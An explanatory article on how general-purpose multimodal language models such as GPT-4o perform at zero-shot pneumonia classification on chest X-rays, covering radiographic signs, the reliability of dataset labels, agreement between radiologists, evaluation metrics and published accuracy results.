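# Zero-shot pneumonia classification on chest X-rays by general-purpose multimodal language models

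## Chest X-rays, pneumonia and general-purpose models

In zero-shot pneumonia classification, a general-purpose AI model receives a chest X-ray and a written instruction, but no worked examples, and answers whether the image shows pneumonia. The models are multimodal language models, which take text and images as input and answer in text. Most of the pneumonia tests have used GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not build for radiology. Prahallad and Prahallad (2025) ran a typical test in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance in Classifying Pneumonia from Chest X-Ray Images*. They sent GPT-4o 400 X-rays of young children, half labelled normal and half labelled pneumonia, and asked it to answer "normal" or "pneumonia" for each.

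Pneumonia is a lung infection in which the air sacs, or alveoli, can fill with fluid or pus. It killed more than 808,000 children under five in 2017, according to World Health Organization figures cited by Prahallad and Prahallad. They attribute the high mortality partly to late diagnosis and a lack of equipment in poor regions, which is why there is interest in reading X-rays quickly and cheaply.

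### What an X-ray records

An X-ray machine sends radiation through the body to a detector on the far side. NIBIB's *X-rays* (2013), a fact sheet from the US National Institutes of Health, explains that tissues absorb different amounts of radiation and the detector records what is left, so the picture consists of shadows. In a uniform material, intensity falls exponentially with thickness, I = I₀e^(−μx), where I₀ is the intensity before the material, I the intensity after it, x the thickness and μ the attenuation coefficient. According to teaching material from the Open University, bone has a much higher coefficient than soft tissue, and soft tissue has a higher one than air. Bone therefore appears white and air black. MedlinePlus' *X-ray* notes that muscle, fat and fluid appear as shades of grey.

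Chest films are hard to read in large part because water, pus and blood absorb X-rays to much the same degree. A healthy lung is mostly air and looks dark. If something replaces the air, the lung looks pale. The film shows where this has happened and roughly how much of the lung it affects, but not what has replaced the air. A frontal film also flattens the chest onto one plane. Andronikou, Lambert and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for the use of chest radiographs in community-acquired pneumonia in children*, report that the heart, the diaphragm and other normal soft tissue mask up to 40% of the lung on a single view.

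### How pneumonia looks, and what looks like it

The best-known sign of pneumonia on a chest X-ray is consolidation, an evenly pale area where fluid or other material has replaced the air in the alveoli. *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier et al., 2024), which radiologists use as a reference for terminology, cautions that the word describes an appearance and does not indicate the cause.

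The same physics explains two further signs. The bronchi, the branching airways, are mostly invisible on a normal film because both they and the surrounding lung hold air. When the surrounding lung fills and the bronchi stay open, the bronchi show up as dark branches on a pale background, a sign called an air bronchogram. The edge of the heart is visible only because dark lung lies against it. When that part of the lung fills, the edge disappears, which radiologists call the silhouette sign. The lost edge helps to locate the disease. An infiltrate in the right middle lobe erases the right heart border, which distinguishes it from consolidation in the right lower lobe, according to *Pulmonary nodules and pneumonia*, a German diagnostic guideline. Lower-lobe disease tends to blur the diaphragm instead. A lost border does not prove lung disease, because a sunken breastbone can also cause one,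 as Bankier and colleagues mention.

*Host, Pathogen, and Pulmonary Anatomy in Pneumonia* (Biciusca, Vogl and colleagues, 2026) describes three common patterns of pneumonia. Lobar pneumonia consolidates one lobe, with a sharp margin and air bronchograms. Bronchopneumonia causes irregular patches in several places, often in both lungs. Interstitial pneumonia, which viruses and organisms such as *Mycoplasma* often cause, appears as a net of fine lines. Unlike consolidation, these lines come from inflammatory cells entering and thickening the walls between the alveoli, according to *Imaging Features of Pulmonary Infections*. These diffuse markings are fainter than a consolidated lobe, and readers agree less about them.

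Several other conditions produce the same shadows.

- **Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis).** Lung that has lost its air is pale whether or not it is infected, and it can hide the heart border as well. The clue is volume. A collapsed lobe shrinks and pulls the neighbouring structures towards it, whereas a lobe full of pneumonia keeps its size or even bulges.
- **Fluid overload.** When the heart fails, fluid collects first in the tissue between the alveoli and then in the alveoli themselves. The film can show fine lines, consolidation and air bronchograms, all without infection. *Chest imaging using signs, symbols, and naturalistic images* adds infarction, bleeding, aspiration and trauma to the causes of an air bronchogram.
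- **Poor inspiration.** A patient who has not breathed in fully has less air in the lungs, so the lung bases look crowded and pale. Small children do not hold their breath on request, and *Imaging of Acute Complications of Community-Acquired Pneumonia in the Paediatric Population* accordingly counts the degree of inspiration, along with the rotation of the child, among the things to check before reading the film.

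### The finding and the diagnosis

Consolidation is a finding on an image, whereas pneumonia is a diagnosis of the patient. *Ten Issues for Updating in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* defines the disease as a new infiltrate on imaging together with acute signs and symptoms of a lower respiratory infection. "Infiltrate" is an older word for a pale area, and Bankier and colleagues now discourage its use. For children, the British and American guidelines that Andronikou and colleagues review define pneumonia by signs and symptoms, such as fever, cough and laboured breathing. They do not recommend a routine X-ray in uncomplicated cases, because it cannot reliably distinguish viral from bacterial pneumonia and so does little to help doctors decide whether to give antibiotics. Doctors also listen to the chest, measure blood oxygen and may order blood tests, such as one for C-reactive protein, which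 rises with inflammation.

X-ray findings and the clinical diagnosis of pneumonia often disagree. In *Chest Radiograph Findings in Childhood Pneumonia Cases From the Multisite PERCH Study*, Fancourt, Deloria Knoll and colleagues (2017) examined films of children under five in seven countries who were hospitalized with severe or very severe pneumonia by the WHO's clinical criteria. Of 3,587 readable films, 1,652 (46%) were normal. The children with normal films were still clearly ill, as 62% had crackles in the chest and 26% had low blood oxygen, compared with 45% who had low oxygen among those with abnormal films. The clinical criteria are broad and include children with other illnesses, so some of the 1,652 probably did not have pneumonia, while others had pneumonia that the film did not show. The proportions cannot be determined from the study. Consolidation on the film does carry information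 about the patient, since 13.5% of the children who had it died within 30 days, compared with 4.9% of those with a normal film.

Whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia also depends on the kind of infection. In *Lung ultrasound combined with C-reactive protein for identifying a bacterial component*, radiologists found consolidation in 17 of 25 hospitalised children with a bacterial infection of the lower airways or lungs but in only 2 of 75 with a viral one; 42 of the 75 had no radiographic sign of pneumonia. According to *Diagnostic and Prognostic Roles of Procalcitonin and Other Tools in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, an X-ray may also be negative because it was taken early, or because the patient is dehydrated or has a weak immune system. Conversely, Andronikou and colleagues cite reports of infiltrates in 5–19% of children who had a fever but no sign of a lower respiratory infection, and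 they suspect that some of these are over-readings.

A model given only the image can at best detect the finding. If the reference labels are based on the diagnosis, part of the model's score will depend on information that is not in the image.

### How an image reaches the model

Hospitals store X-rays in a format called DICOM, which combines the pixel values with a header containing details such as the patient's age and the view. The pixels commonly have 12 bits or more, which gives at least 4,096 levels of grey. GPT-4o cannot read DICOM files. OpenAI's developer guide, *Images and vision*, lists PNG, JPEG, WEBP and non-animated GIF as the accepted types, so somebody has to convert the X-ray first, usually to an 8-bit image with 256 levels. This requires choosing a "window", the range of original values to spread over the 256 levels. Values below the window turn black and values above it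 turn white, so a bad choice can erase faint interstitial markings before the image reaches the model. The conversion also removes the header, but OpenAI states that the model does not process file names or metadata anyway. Public datasets mostly come as JPEG or PNG files, for which somebody else has already chosen the window.

Resizing comes next. For GPT-4o at the high-detail setting, OpenAI's system first shrinks the image to fit a square of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. If the shorter side is still above 768 pixels, the system shrinks the image again until that side is 768. Then it counts how many squares of 512 pixels it needs to cover the result and charges 170 tokens for each, plus a base of 85. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles its input; in text it is a word or part of one.)

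A film of 3,000 by 2,500 pixels shrinks to about 2,048 by 1,707 and then to 921 by 768, which leaves fewer than a tenth of the original pixels. Four squares cover the result, for a total of 4 × 170 + 85 = 765 tokens. At the low-detail setting, OpenAI gives the model a version of only 512 by 512 pixels, for 85 tokens. Prahallad and Prahallad limited the longest side of their images to 2,048 pixels before sending them, but any film whose shorter side still exceeded 768 pixels was then shrunk again.

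OpenAI's newer models instead cover the image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and by default GPT-6 Astra keeps any ordinary film at its original dimensions. It would cover the same 3,000 by 2,500 pixel picture with 7,426 patches. A fine line lost in GPT-4o's resizing may therefore still be present in a later model's input, which is one reason not to assume that older results apply to newer models.

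A neural network called the encoder then turns the pieces of the image into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the tokens of the written instruction. OpenAI's guide gives the arithmetic above as a pricing rule and does not describe GPT-4o's encoder, so the token count indicates only how finely the system cuts up the image.

The model produces its answer from this combined input by next-word prediction. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the system picks one and appends it, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The label "PNEUMONIA" is thus a likely continuation of a text that includes an image. Prahallad and Prahallad asked GPT-4o for a label and a confidence between 0 and 1, and the model generated both in this way. Nothing in this procedure ensures that labels given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct nine times out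 of ten. One of their prompts required the model to list visual features before the label. The order of the answer can affect the label, because the model predicts it from an input that now includes the listed features.

OpenAI warns in its guide that the model is not suitable for interpreting specialised medical images such as CT scans, and that nobody should use it for medical advice. It also notes that the model has trouble with precise spatial localisation and rotated images.

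### Zero-shot and its neighbours

Prahallad and Prahallad define zero-shot learning as recognising categories that were absent from a model's training. Outsiders cannot check this for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. The children's X-rays in their test may have been in that data, since they came from the public Guangzhou set, which had been online since 2018. It is safer to call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples and the tester has not trained the model for the task. This definition applies whether or not the model's earlier training included similar material.

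In few-shot prompting, the tester puts solved examples in the prompt before the new case, such as ten X-rays with their labels. This does not change the model's weights, which are its internal parameters. Fine-tuning does change them, by training the model further on labelled examples. A trained classifier is more specialized still. It is an image model that its developers trained on labelled X-rays to output a score for named findings, and it cannot hold a conversation about them.

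The word "zero-shot" also has an older use in radiology AI that is easy to confuse with the one here. Models such as CheXzero learn from pairs of chest X-rays and radiologists' reports to place an image close to the text that belongs to it. Pellegrini, Keicher and colleagues (2023), in *Xplainer*, show how such matching becomes a diagnosis. For each sign of pneumonia they write one sentence stating that the sign is present and one stating that it is absent, measure how similar the X-ray is to each, and convert the two similarities into a probability P(oᵢ) that the sign is there. The score for the disease is the average of the logarithms over all N signs:

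score = (1/N) · Σ log P(oᵢ)

They also name the disease in every sentence, because a lung opacity alone could equally indicate atelectasis or oedema. The method counts as zero-shot because nobody labelled the training images by disease. But the underlying model was trained on a large collection of chest X-rays with expert descriptions, so it is a specialist model and its results are not evidence about how GPT-4o performs.

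Results from language models that read written reports don't measure how well a model classifies X-rays either. In *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology*, Liu, Hyland and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 sentences from radiology reports and no images. A radiologist had already interpreted the X-ray, and the model only had to work out what the sentence meant. When Liu and colleagues let GPT-4 answer "uncertain" and set those cases aside, the number of positive pneumonia cases fell from 111 to 16. For pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, it fell only from 18 to 17. Radiologists tend to report a pneumothorax as present and a pneumonia as possible, which reflects the difference between a finding and a diagnosis.

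### Sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and AUC

A test of a yes-or-no classifier sorts the images into four groups. The table below uses the test portion of the Guangzhou set, which has 390 images labelled pneumonia and 234 labelled normal. The model's answers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Labelled pneumonia (390) | Labelled normal (234) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "pneumonia" | 351 (true positives) | 117 (false positives) |
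| Model answers "normal" | 39 (false negatives) | 117 (true negatives) |

Sensitivity is the share of pneumonia images that the model classifies as pneumonia, here 351/390, or 90%. Specificity is the share of normal images that it classifies as normal, here 117/234, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label, here (351 + 117)/624, or 75%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, here 70%.

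Accuracy doesn't distinguish missed cases from false alarms. A second model that called all 234 normal images normal but recognised only 234 of the 390 pneumonias would also score 75%, yet it would miss 156 sick children, compared with 39 for the first model. Accuracy also depends on the mix of images. A program that always answered "pneumonia" would reach 62.5% on this test, because that is the share of pneumonia images, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, as it would be for any constant answer. If the first model kept its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where one film in ten showed pneumonia, its accuracy would drop from 75% to 54%. Prahallad and Prahallad drew 200 images from each class, which makes accuracy and balanced accuracy equal, but they report no sensitivity or specificity, so the balance between missed cases and false alarms is unknown.

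The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to models that give each image a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen pneumonia image scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. If three pneumonia images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two normal ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the pneumonia image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every pneumonia image scores higher than every normal one.

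Turning scores into yes-or-no answers requires a decision threshold, the score at which the answer switches. Lowering the threshold can raise sensitivity and lower specificity, but never the reverse. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a model can rank images well and still give poor yes-or-no answers. If the only output available is the word "pneumonia" or "normal", each image has one of two possible scores, and the AUC equals the balanced accuracy.

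## What counts as a correct pneumonia label

Testers mark a model's answer as right or wrong by comparing it with a label from a chosen source, called the reference standard. For a chest X-ray, the label may come from doctors who looked at the image, software that searched a written report, a panel that applied a fixed protocol, or laboratory tests on the patient. These sources often disagree about the same X-ray, so a model's accuracy depends partly on which one the tester chose.

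### The Guangzhou set

The dataset that Prahallad and Prahallad used comes from one hospital, Guangzhou Women and Children's Medical Center, which took the X-rays during routine care of children aged one to five. Bachir, Bachir and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Free Classification of Pediatric Pneumonia on Chest Radiographs*, report that the dataset's curators removed low-quality and unreadable films, two expert physicians reviewed the labels, and a third physician checked the test films again. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the resulting counts in *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia*.

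| | Normal | Bacterial pneumonia | Viral pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training part | 1,349 | 2,538 | 1,345 | 5,232 |
| Test part | 234 | 242 | 148 | 624 |
| Whole set | 1,583 | 2,780 | 1,493 | 5,856 |

Yao and colleagues add that it is unclear which clinical criteria, if any, the physicians used besides the image. If they used none, "pneumonia" in this set means that two doctors thought the X-ray looked like pneumonia. The label is closer to a diagnosis if they also knew the blood test results or the course of the illness. The bacterial and viral labels are the most doubtful, because the two types of pneumonia often look alike on X-rays.

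It is also unclear how many children the 5,856 images represent. Bachir and colleagues state that the public set has no patient identifiers. However, the pneumonia files have names such as "person1906_bacteria_4803" (seen in a mirror of the set, *Pediatric Chest X-ray Pneumonia (Bacterial vs Viral vs Normal) Dataset*), and the first number appears to identify a child. In *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*, Shahi and Bagale (2025) found some of these numbers in both the training and test parts. But *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* (2025), which used a resized copy of the set, states that all images of one child stay in the same part.

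The dataset's download page leaves unclear whether any child's X-rays appear in both the training and test sets. The January 2018 version, Kermany's *Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images for Classification*, states that the two sets contain different patients only for the eye scans published alongside the X-rays. The June version, *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, states this for "the images" in general. Finding the same patient numbers in both folders does not prove that the same children are in both, since the numbering could have restarted in each folder.

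Overlap between the training and test parts mainly inflates the scores of classifiers trained on the dataset. For a zero-shot test, it matters more whether the test part includes several films from the same child. Such films resemble each other, so the 390 pneumonia images would carry less information than images from 390 different children, and the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow.

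### Labels from reports and labels from images

Two physicians can grade 6,000 films but could hardly grade 100,000, so the larger public collections take their labels from reports that radiologists had already written for patient care. ChestX-ray14, released by the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients. According to Stanford ML Group, language-processing software extracted the dataset's labels, up to 14 per image, from the reports. CheXpert has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital, according to *Explanatory Analysis and Rectification of the Pitfalls in COVID-19 Datasets* (2021). MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, also has labels derived from reports.

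Labeling software looks for the name of a disease in the report and then for words around it that deny or qualify it. "No evidence of pneumonia" becomes a negative label, and "opacity, possibly pneumonia" becomes an uncertain one in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. If the report does not mention pneumonia, the label stays blank, and researchers usually count it as negative.

The uncertain category matters more for pneumonia than for most findings because radiologists often report pneumonia only as a possibility, as Liu and colleagues' results showed. A tester can count uncertain films as positive, count them as negative or drop them. If 20 of 100 reports affirm pneumonia, 30 call it possible and 50 deny it, these rules give positive shares of 50%, 20% and 29% respectively. *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (2026)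 extracts a balanced subset of 3,350 normal and 3,350 pneumonia images from a collection with uncertainty labels. This subset allows a clean two-way test but no longer represents the films the hospital took.

The best-known criticism of ChestX-ray14 comes from the radiologist Oakden-Rayner, who examined the images behind the labels in 2020. Kale and Bajwa (2026) summarise it in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*. Nobody had verified the labels image by image, and some positive labels belonged to films taken after treatment. For example, a film might still be labelled "pneumothorax" after a chest tube had drained the air. Scoring against that label would mark a model wrong for correctly finding no air around the lung, and right if it had merely learned to recognise chest tubes.

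Kale and Bajwa repeated their ChestX-ray14 pneumothorax test on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined the air on each image. One model, Lingshu-7B, detected 67% of the cases in the first collection and 86% in the second. The collections differed in their images as well as their labels, so the labels may explain only part of the gain. Two other models detected no cases in either collection, which poor labels cannot explain.

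Pneumonia labels have a similar weakness. The radiologist who wrote the report often knew about the patient's fever and had earlier films for comparison, and may have written "pneumonia" about an opacity that would be ambiguous on its own. Or they may have written only "right basal opacity, unchanged" because the referring doctor already knew the diagnosis, and the software would then find no pneumonia to record. Flanders, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*, note that large language models can now extract labels from reports without task-specific training. This should reduce misreadings, but it cannot recover what the radiologist left out.

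For the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia set, radiologists re-read images from the NIH collection and drew boxes around opacities that suggested pneumonia. They labeled the remaining images as either normal or abnormal in some other way. Because the boxes show where the opacities are, a tester can also check whether a model points to the right part of the lung. The labels are still opinions about images, and the radiologists could not examine the patients.

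### How often readers agree

Whose label a test uses matters mainly when experts disagree about pneumonia. Voigt, Thiele and colleagues (2021), in *Interobserver agreement in interpretation of chest radiographs for pediatric community acquired pneumonia*, measured agreement in pedCAPNETZ, a German study of childhood pneumonia. Two external paediatric radiologists independently read the films of 233 children, median age two, who had symptoms of pneumonia and whose local radiologist had confirmed it on the X-ray. Mixed in with these were 12 films of healthy children.

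| | Radiologist 2: pneumonia | Radiologist 2: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1: pneumonia | 143 | 32 |
| Radiologist 1: no pneumonia | 15 | 55 |

The two agreed on 198 of 245 films, or 81%. Some of this agreement would have arisen by chance, because both said "pneumonia" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reader had assigned the same number of positive labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Radiologist 1 labeled 175 of the 245 films as pneumonia and radiologist 2 labeled 158, so pₑ = (175 × 158 + 70 × 87)/245² = 0.56, and κ = (0.81 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.56.

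The same table can be used to score one radiologist against the other, as a model would be scored. With radiologist 1 as the reference, radiologist 2 has a sensitivity of 143/175 (82%) and a specificity of 55/70 (79%). With the roles reversed, radiologist 1 has a sensitivity of 143/158 (91%) and a specificity of 55/87 (63%). Both calculations use the same readings, and the apparent difference in skill arises because radiologist 1 said "pneumonia" more often.

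Both external radiologists confirmed the pneumonia in only 143 of the 233 sick children (61%), and in 43 (18%) neither did. The local radiologists had the advantage of clinical information. The selection also made disagreement more likely, because children entered the study only if the local radiologist had diagnosed pneumonia, so the external readers could only remove cases. Children whose pneumonia at least one external reader confirmed had a median C-reactive protein more than twice as high as the others and had been ill for longer, but the two groups did not differ significantly in oxygen saturation, breathing rate or the germs that the laboratory found.

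Agreement also depended on the sign. Kappa was 0.64 for fluid around the lung, 0.45 for consolidation, 0.17 for interstitial patterns, and 0.14 for "other infiltrates", the World Health Organization's category for fainter markings. Percentage agreement alone can mislead. For the diagnosis of interstitial pneumonia, the two radiologists agreed on 84% of films, but kappa was 0.03 because they rarely made the diagnosis and almost never made it on the same film.

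Other studies of children give a wide range.

- *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* compared the first report with a specialist's second reading for 169 films in northern England. The two disagreed on 22% of films, with a kappa of 0.70, and on 26% of those from children under five. Patchy changes and changes near the centre of the chest caused most of the disputes.
- In Kenya, two readers who used the WHO's standard definitions reached a kappa of 0.68 for radiologically confirmed pneumonia, according to *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*. When the same readers saw a film twice, they gave the same answer on this point 89–93% of the time.
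- *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays* cites a study of 803 films in which two paediatric radiologists, also following the WHO's guidelines, reached 0.725.
- Three paediatric residents, reading 200 films of wheezing children without such a protocol, reached only 0.2 in *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children*.

Kappa varies with the mix of cases, so these figures can't be strictly ranked, but the studies that used the WHO's protocol report some of the highest values. *The radiological diagnosis of pneumonia in children* explains that the WHO published the protocol in 2001 because trials of vaccines against bacterial pneumonia needed an outcome that different research groups could measure the same way. Such a narrow definition makes labels more repeatable but excludes many fainter pneumonias.

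Radiologists disagree about adults' films as well as children's. For *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) had four radiologists label films from ChestX-ray14 for pneumonia and scored each against the other readers. They used the F1 score, which is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The four radiologists scored between 0.36 and 0.44. If two readers each label 100 films as pneumonia, an F1 of 0.4 means that only 40 films get the label from both.

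### Bacterial or viral

Labeling the type of pneumonia is even harder. Yao and colleagues collected chest X-rays at a children's hospital in Hainan and used laboratory tests for the pathogen as part of the reference standard. Four radiologists with three to eight years of experience then classified a sample of the X-rays as normal, bacterial or viral, with the help of blood results.

Gillette, Lu and Heston (2025), in *Large Language Models Perform at Chance Level*, cite this study for the finding that radiologists recognised only 15–21% of viral pneumonias. That figure appears to rest on a mistake in the original table, where the recall (sensitivity) and precision columns seem to have been swapped. For viral pneumonia, the table prints recall of 9–21% for the four readers and precision of 40%, 30%, 20% and 30%, which correspond to 8, 6, 4 and 6 films out of 20. A fixed denominator fits sensitivity,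 which is calculated from the number of viral films, but not precision, which is calculated from the number of films each reader called viral. Once the columns are exchanged, every reader's answers add up to the same 313 films, so the radiologists probably recognised 20–40% of the viral cases.

That is still poor, but it measures whether the radiologists named the right cause. The corrected counts also show how often they noticed any pneumonia, whichever cause they named. Three of the four did so in 74–88% of the 84 children who had it. The fourth, a resident, did so in only 37% and called almost every normal film normal. A three-way test, in which a model must answer "bacterial, viral or normal", therefore combines detecting pneumonia, which most of these radiologists did fairly well, with naming its cause, which they mostly failed to do. Its overall accuracy is not comparable with that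 of a yes-or-no test.

### X-ray against CT

All of these comparisons compare one reading of a film with another, and readers can agree and still be wrong. Computed tomography (CT) is a stricter check. It combines X-ray measurements from many angles into cross-sections, in which the heart and diaphragm don't hide the lung behind them. CT can therefore reveal a consolidation that was not visible on the film, or show that a pale area on the film was collapsed lung or overlapping tissue.

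Some answers that match an X-ray label would be errors if CT were the reference. If a child has a consolidation behind the heart that no radiologist can see on the frontal film, the X-ray label is "normal", and a model that answers "normal" is marked correct even though it missed the disease. CT would reveal the consolidation, but a diagnosis of pneumonia requires more than that finding. Doctors avoid CT in children because of the radiation, as Yao and colleagues point out. The published descriptions of the Guangzhou labels mention no CT scans, so nobody can say how many of the dataset's 1,583 normal films come from children with a hidden pneumonia.

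### One faint opacity under several standards

Whether a model's answer counts as correct can depend on the reference label. In an invented case, a model answers "pneumonia" for a three-year-old with a cough and a fever, whose X-ray shows a faint pale patch at the base of the right lung. Two radiologists also call it pneumonia, but a third thinks the lung base only looks crowded because the child had not breathed in fully.

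| Reference standard | Label | Mark for the answer "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three radiologists | Pneumonia | Correct |
| The third radiologist alone | Normal | False positive |
| Positive only if all three agree | Normal | False positive |
| Only films on which all three agree | None | Not counted |
| Report with "possible pneumonia", uncertain counted as positive | Pneumonia | Correct |
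| The same report, uncertain counted as negative | Normal | False positive |
| CT that shows clear lungs | Normal | False positive |
| Doctor's diagnosis from symptoms and blood tests | Pneumonia | Correct |

The model's single answer about the image is correct under three of the standards and a false positive under four. Another standard excludes the image from the test.

Films on which radiologists disagree limit the accuracy that can be expected on a test. Suppose that three radiologists agree on 70 of 100 films and split two to one on the other 30, and that the tester takes each label from one of the three at random. The highest expected accuracy is 90%, achieved by always giving the majority answer, which matches all 70 undisputed labels and on average 20 of the 30 disputed ones. The pedCAPNETZ data impose a similar limit because the two external radiologists disagreed on 47 films. Any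 yes-or-no answer on one of those films contradicts one of the radiologists, so no set of answers can average more than 90.4% accuracy against the two.

Label errors also shrink the differences between models. Let *a* be a model's accuracy against the truth and *e* the share of wrong labels, and assume that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the labels. The model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

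measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90% and a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82%. The wrong labels lower both scores and shrink the difference between the models from ten points to eight.

The model's mistakes are often related to the graders' mistakes, which can inflate its measured accuracy. If the graders mistook collapsed lung for pneumonia and the model does the same, the shared error counts as a correct answer. A classifier trained on labels from the same graders can learn their labeling habits and score above the ceiling that unrelated mistakes would impose. A general-purpose model has had less opportunity to learn those habits, unless the test images and their labels were in its training data.

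### Why clean normal films make the task easier

Even a test with good labels can be easy if its makers chose films that are simple to tell apart. The Guangzhou set contains only pneumonia and normal films, so a model can do well on it by detecting that a lung is paler than it should be, without recognising pneumonia.

A program that answers "pneumonia" whenever it finds an abnormal pale area would be right every time on 100 films with visible pneumonia and 100 clean ones. If the tester added 100 films with collapsed lung tissue or fluid from heart failure, the program would call all of them pneumonia. Its sensitivity would stay at 100%, but its specificity would drop to 50% and its accuracy to 67%. The larger test includes the distinction a doctor usually needs to make, because doctors order chest X-rays for people who are ill, and many of those without pneumonia have another lung abnormality.

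In CheXpert, 16,627 of the 224,316 images show no disease and 4,576 have a positive pneumonia label. A test that compared only these two groups would leave out about nine in ten images, including most of those in which another condition looks like pneumonia. The RSNA dataset allows a harder comparison if the tester keeps its separate category of films that are abnormal but have no pneumonia-like opacity.

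Human readers also find clearly normal films easy. Both external radiologists in pedCAPNETZ found no pneumonia in any of the 12 healthy children, and all 47 of their disagreements were about the 233 sick children.

Results from trained classifiers show that the Guangzhou task is easy. Bachir and colleagues uploaded the images to a no-code Google service that builds classifiers, left nearly all settings at their defaults, and got 574 of 582 test images right (98.6%). Their random split may have put films of the same child in both the training and test sets, but this cannot be the main reason for such high scores, because seven standard networks still reached 96–98% when Shahi and Bagale divided the set again so that no patient number appeared in two parts. One of these networks was DenseNet-121, the type used in CheXNet. On ChestX-ray14, where the films without pneumonia include many with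 other diseases, Rajpurkar and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.768 for pneumonia, while Shahi and Bagale's two best networks exceeded 0.997 on the Guangzhou films. Noisier labels and a different patient population also contribute to this gap, but the two studies do not show how much.

Yao and colleagues suspect that the Guangzhou films were also selected for being tidy. The chest is well centred in them and the abnormalities are plain, whereas the team's own unselected films from Hainan show children in odd postures, sometimes with the hand of the adult holding them. They trained the same four types of network on each set, and the average F1 score over the three classes was 0.17 to 0.19 lower in Hainan. Most of the drop came from difficulty telling bacterial from viral cases. The best network still recognised normal films well, with an F1 of 0.95 in Guangzhou and 0.93 in Hainan, but its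 F1 for viral pneumonia fell from 0.71 to 0.39. Viral films were also much rarer in Hainan, which by itself lowers F1.

In *Detection of pneumonia in children through chest radiographs using artificial intelligence*, Togunwa, Babatunde and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the Guangzhou films and tested it on 190 films from Ibadan, Nigeria, which two radiologists had labelled by consensus. Accuracy fell from 86% on the Guangzhou test set to 58% on the Ibadan films, where the network detected 47 of 97 pneumonias. They attribute the drop mainly to differences in equipment and imaging technique. But different doctors also labelled the two sets, and without a second set of readings for the same films, the study cannot distinguish poor performance on Nigerian X-rays from a difference in the doctors' thresholds for pneumonia.

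## How accurately the models label pneumonia

GPT-4o has labelled between 58.5% and 74% of Guangzhou films correctly in published tests. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary trained classifiers exceed 95%. GPT-4.1 reached 80% on a selection of the same films, and Claude 4 Sonnet got 50% because it labelled every film as pneumonia. All of these tests used equal numbers of normal and pneumonia films, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same.

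### Asking for a one-word answer

*Evaluating ChatGPT’s Efficacy in Pediatric Pneumonia Detection From Chest X-Rays* (Chetla, Tandon and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models on 500 X-rays labelled pneumonia and 500 labelled normal. The prompt asked whether the patient had pneumonia and allowed only A or B as an answer. GPT-4 Turbo classified 54.1% of the X-rays correctly and GPT-4o 61.2%.

Chetla and colleagues' results table lists a sensitivity of 85.0%, a specificity of 83.9% and an accuracy of 61.2% for GPT-4o. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because that sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 84% on the 500 pneumonia and 500 normal films. The text puts the specificity at 38%, which is close to what the accuracy implies. A sensitivity of 85% means GPT-4o labeled 425 pneumonia films correctly, and an accuracy of 61.2% means it labeled 612 films correctly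 in all. It would then have labeled 187 normal films correctly, for a specificity of 37.4%, and the other 313 would be false alarms.

| | Labelled pneumonia (500) | Labelled normal (500) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers "pneumonia" | 425 | 313 |
| GPT-4o answers "no pneumonia" | 75 | 187 |
| GPT-4 Turbo answers "pneumonia" | 151 | 110 |
| GPT-4 Turbo answers "no pneumonia" | 349 | 390 |

The published precision, which is the share of "pneumonia" answers that match the label, is 57.6%. This confirms the rebuilt counts, since 425/(425 + 313) is also 57.6%. The misprinted specificity of 83.9% would have given a precision of 84%. GPT-4o called 63% of the normal films pneumonia, not the 16% that the misprint implies. GPT-4 Turbo tended to make the opposite error and missed 70% of the pneumonias.

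The confidence intervals in the letter are also too narrow. For a share p measured on n films, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

The published intervals for sensitivity and specificity correspond to n = 1,000, but each figure was calculated from only 500 films. GPT-4o's intervals should be about 82–88% for sensitivity, instead of 83–87%, and about 33–42% for corrected specificity. The wider intervals don't change the overall conclusions. Even GPT-4 Turbo did slightly better than chance, since it answered "pneumonia" for 30% of the pneumonia films and 22% of the normal ones, a difference of 8 percentage points (margin of error about 5).

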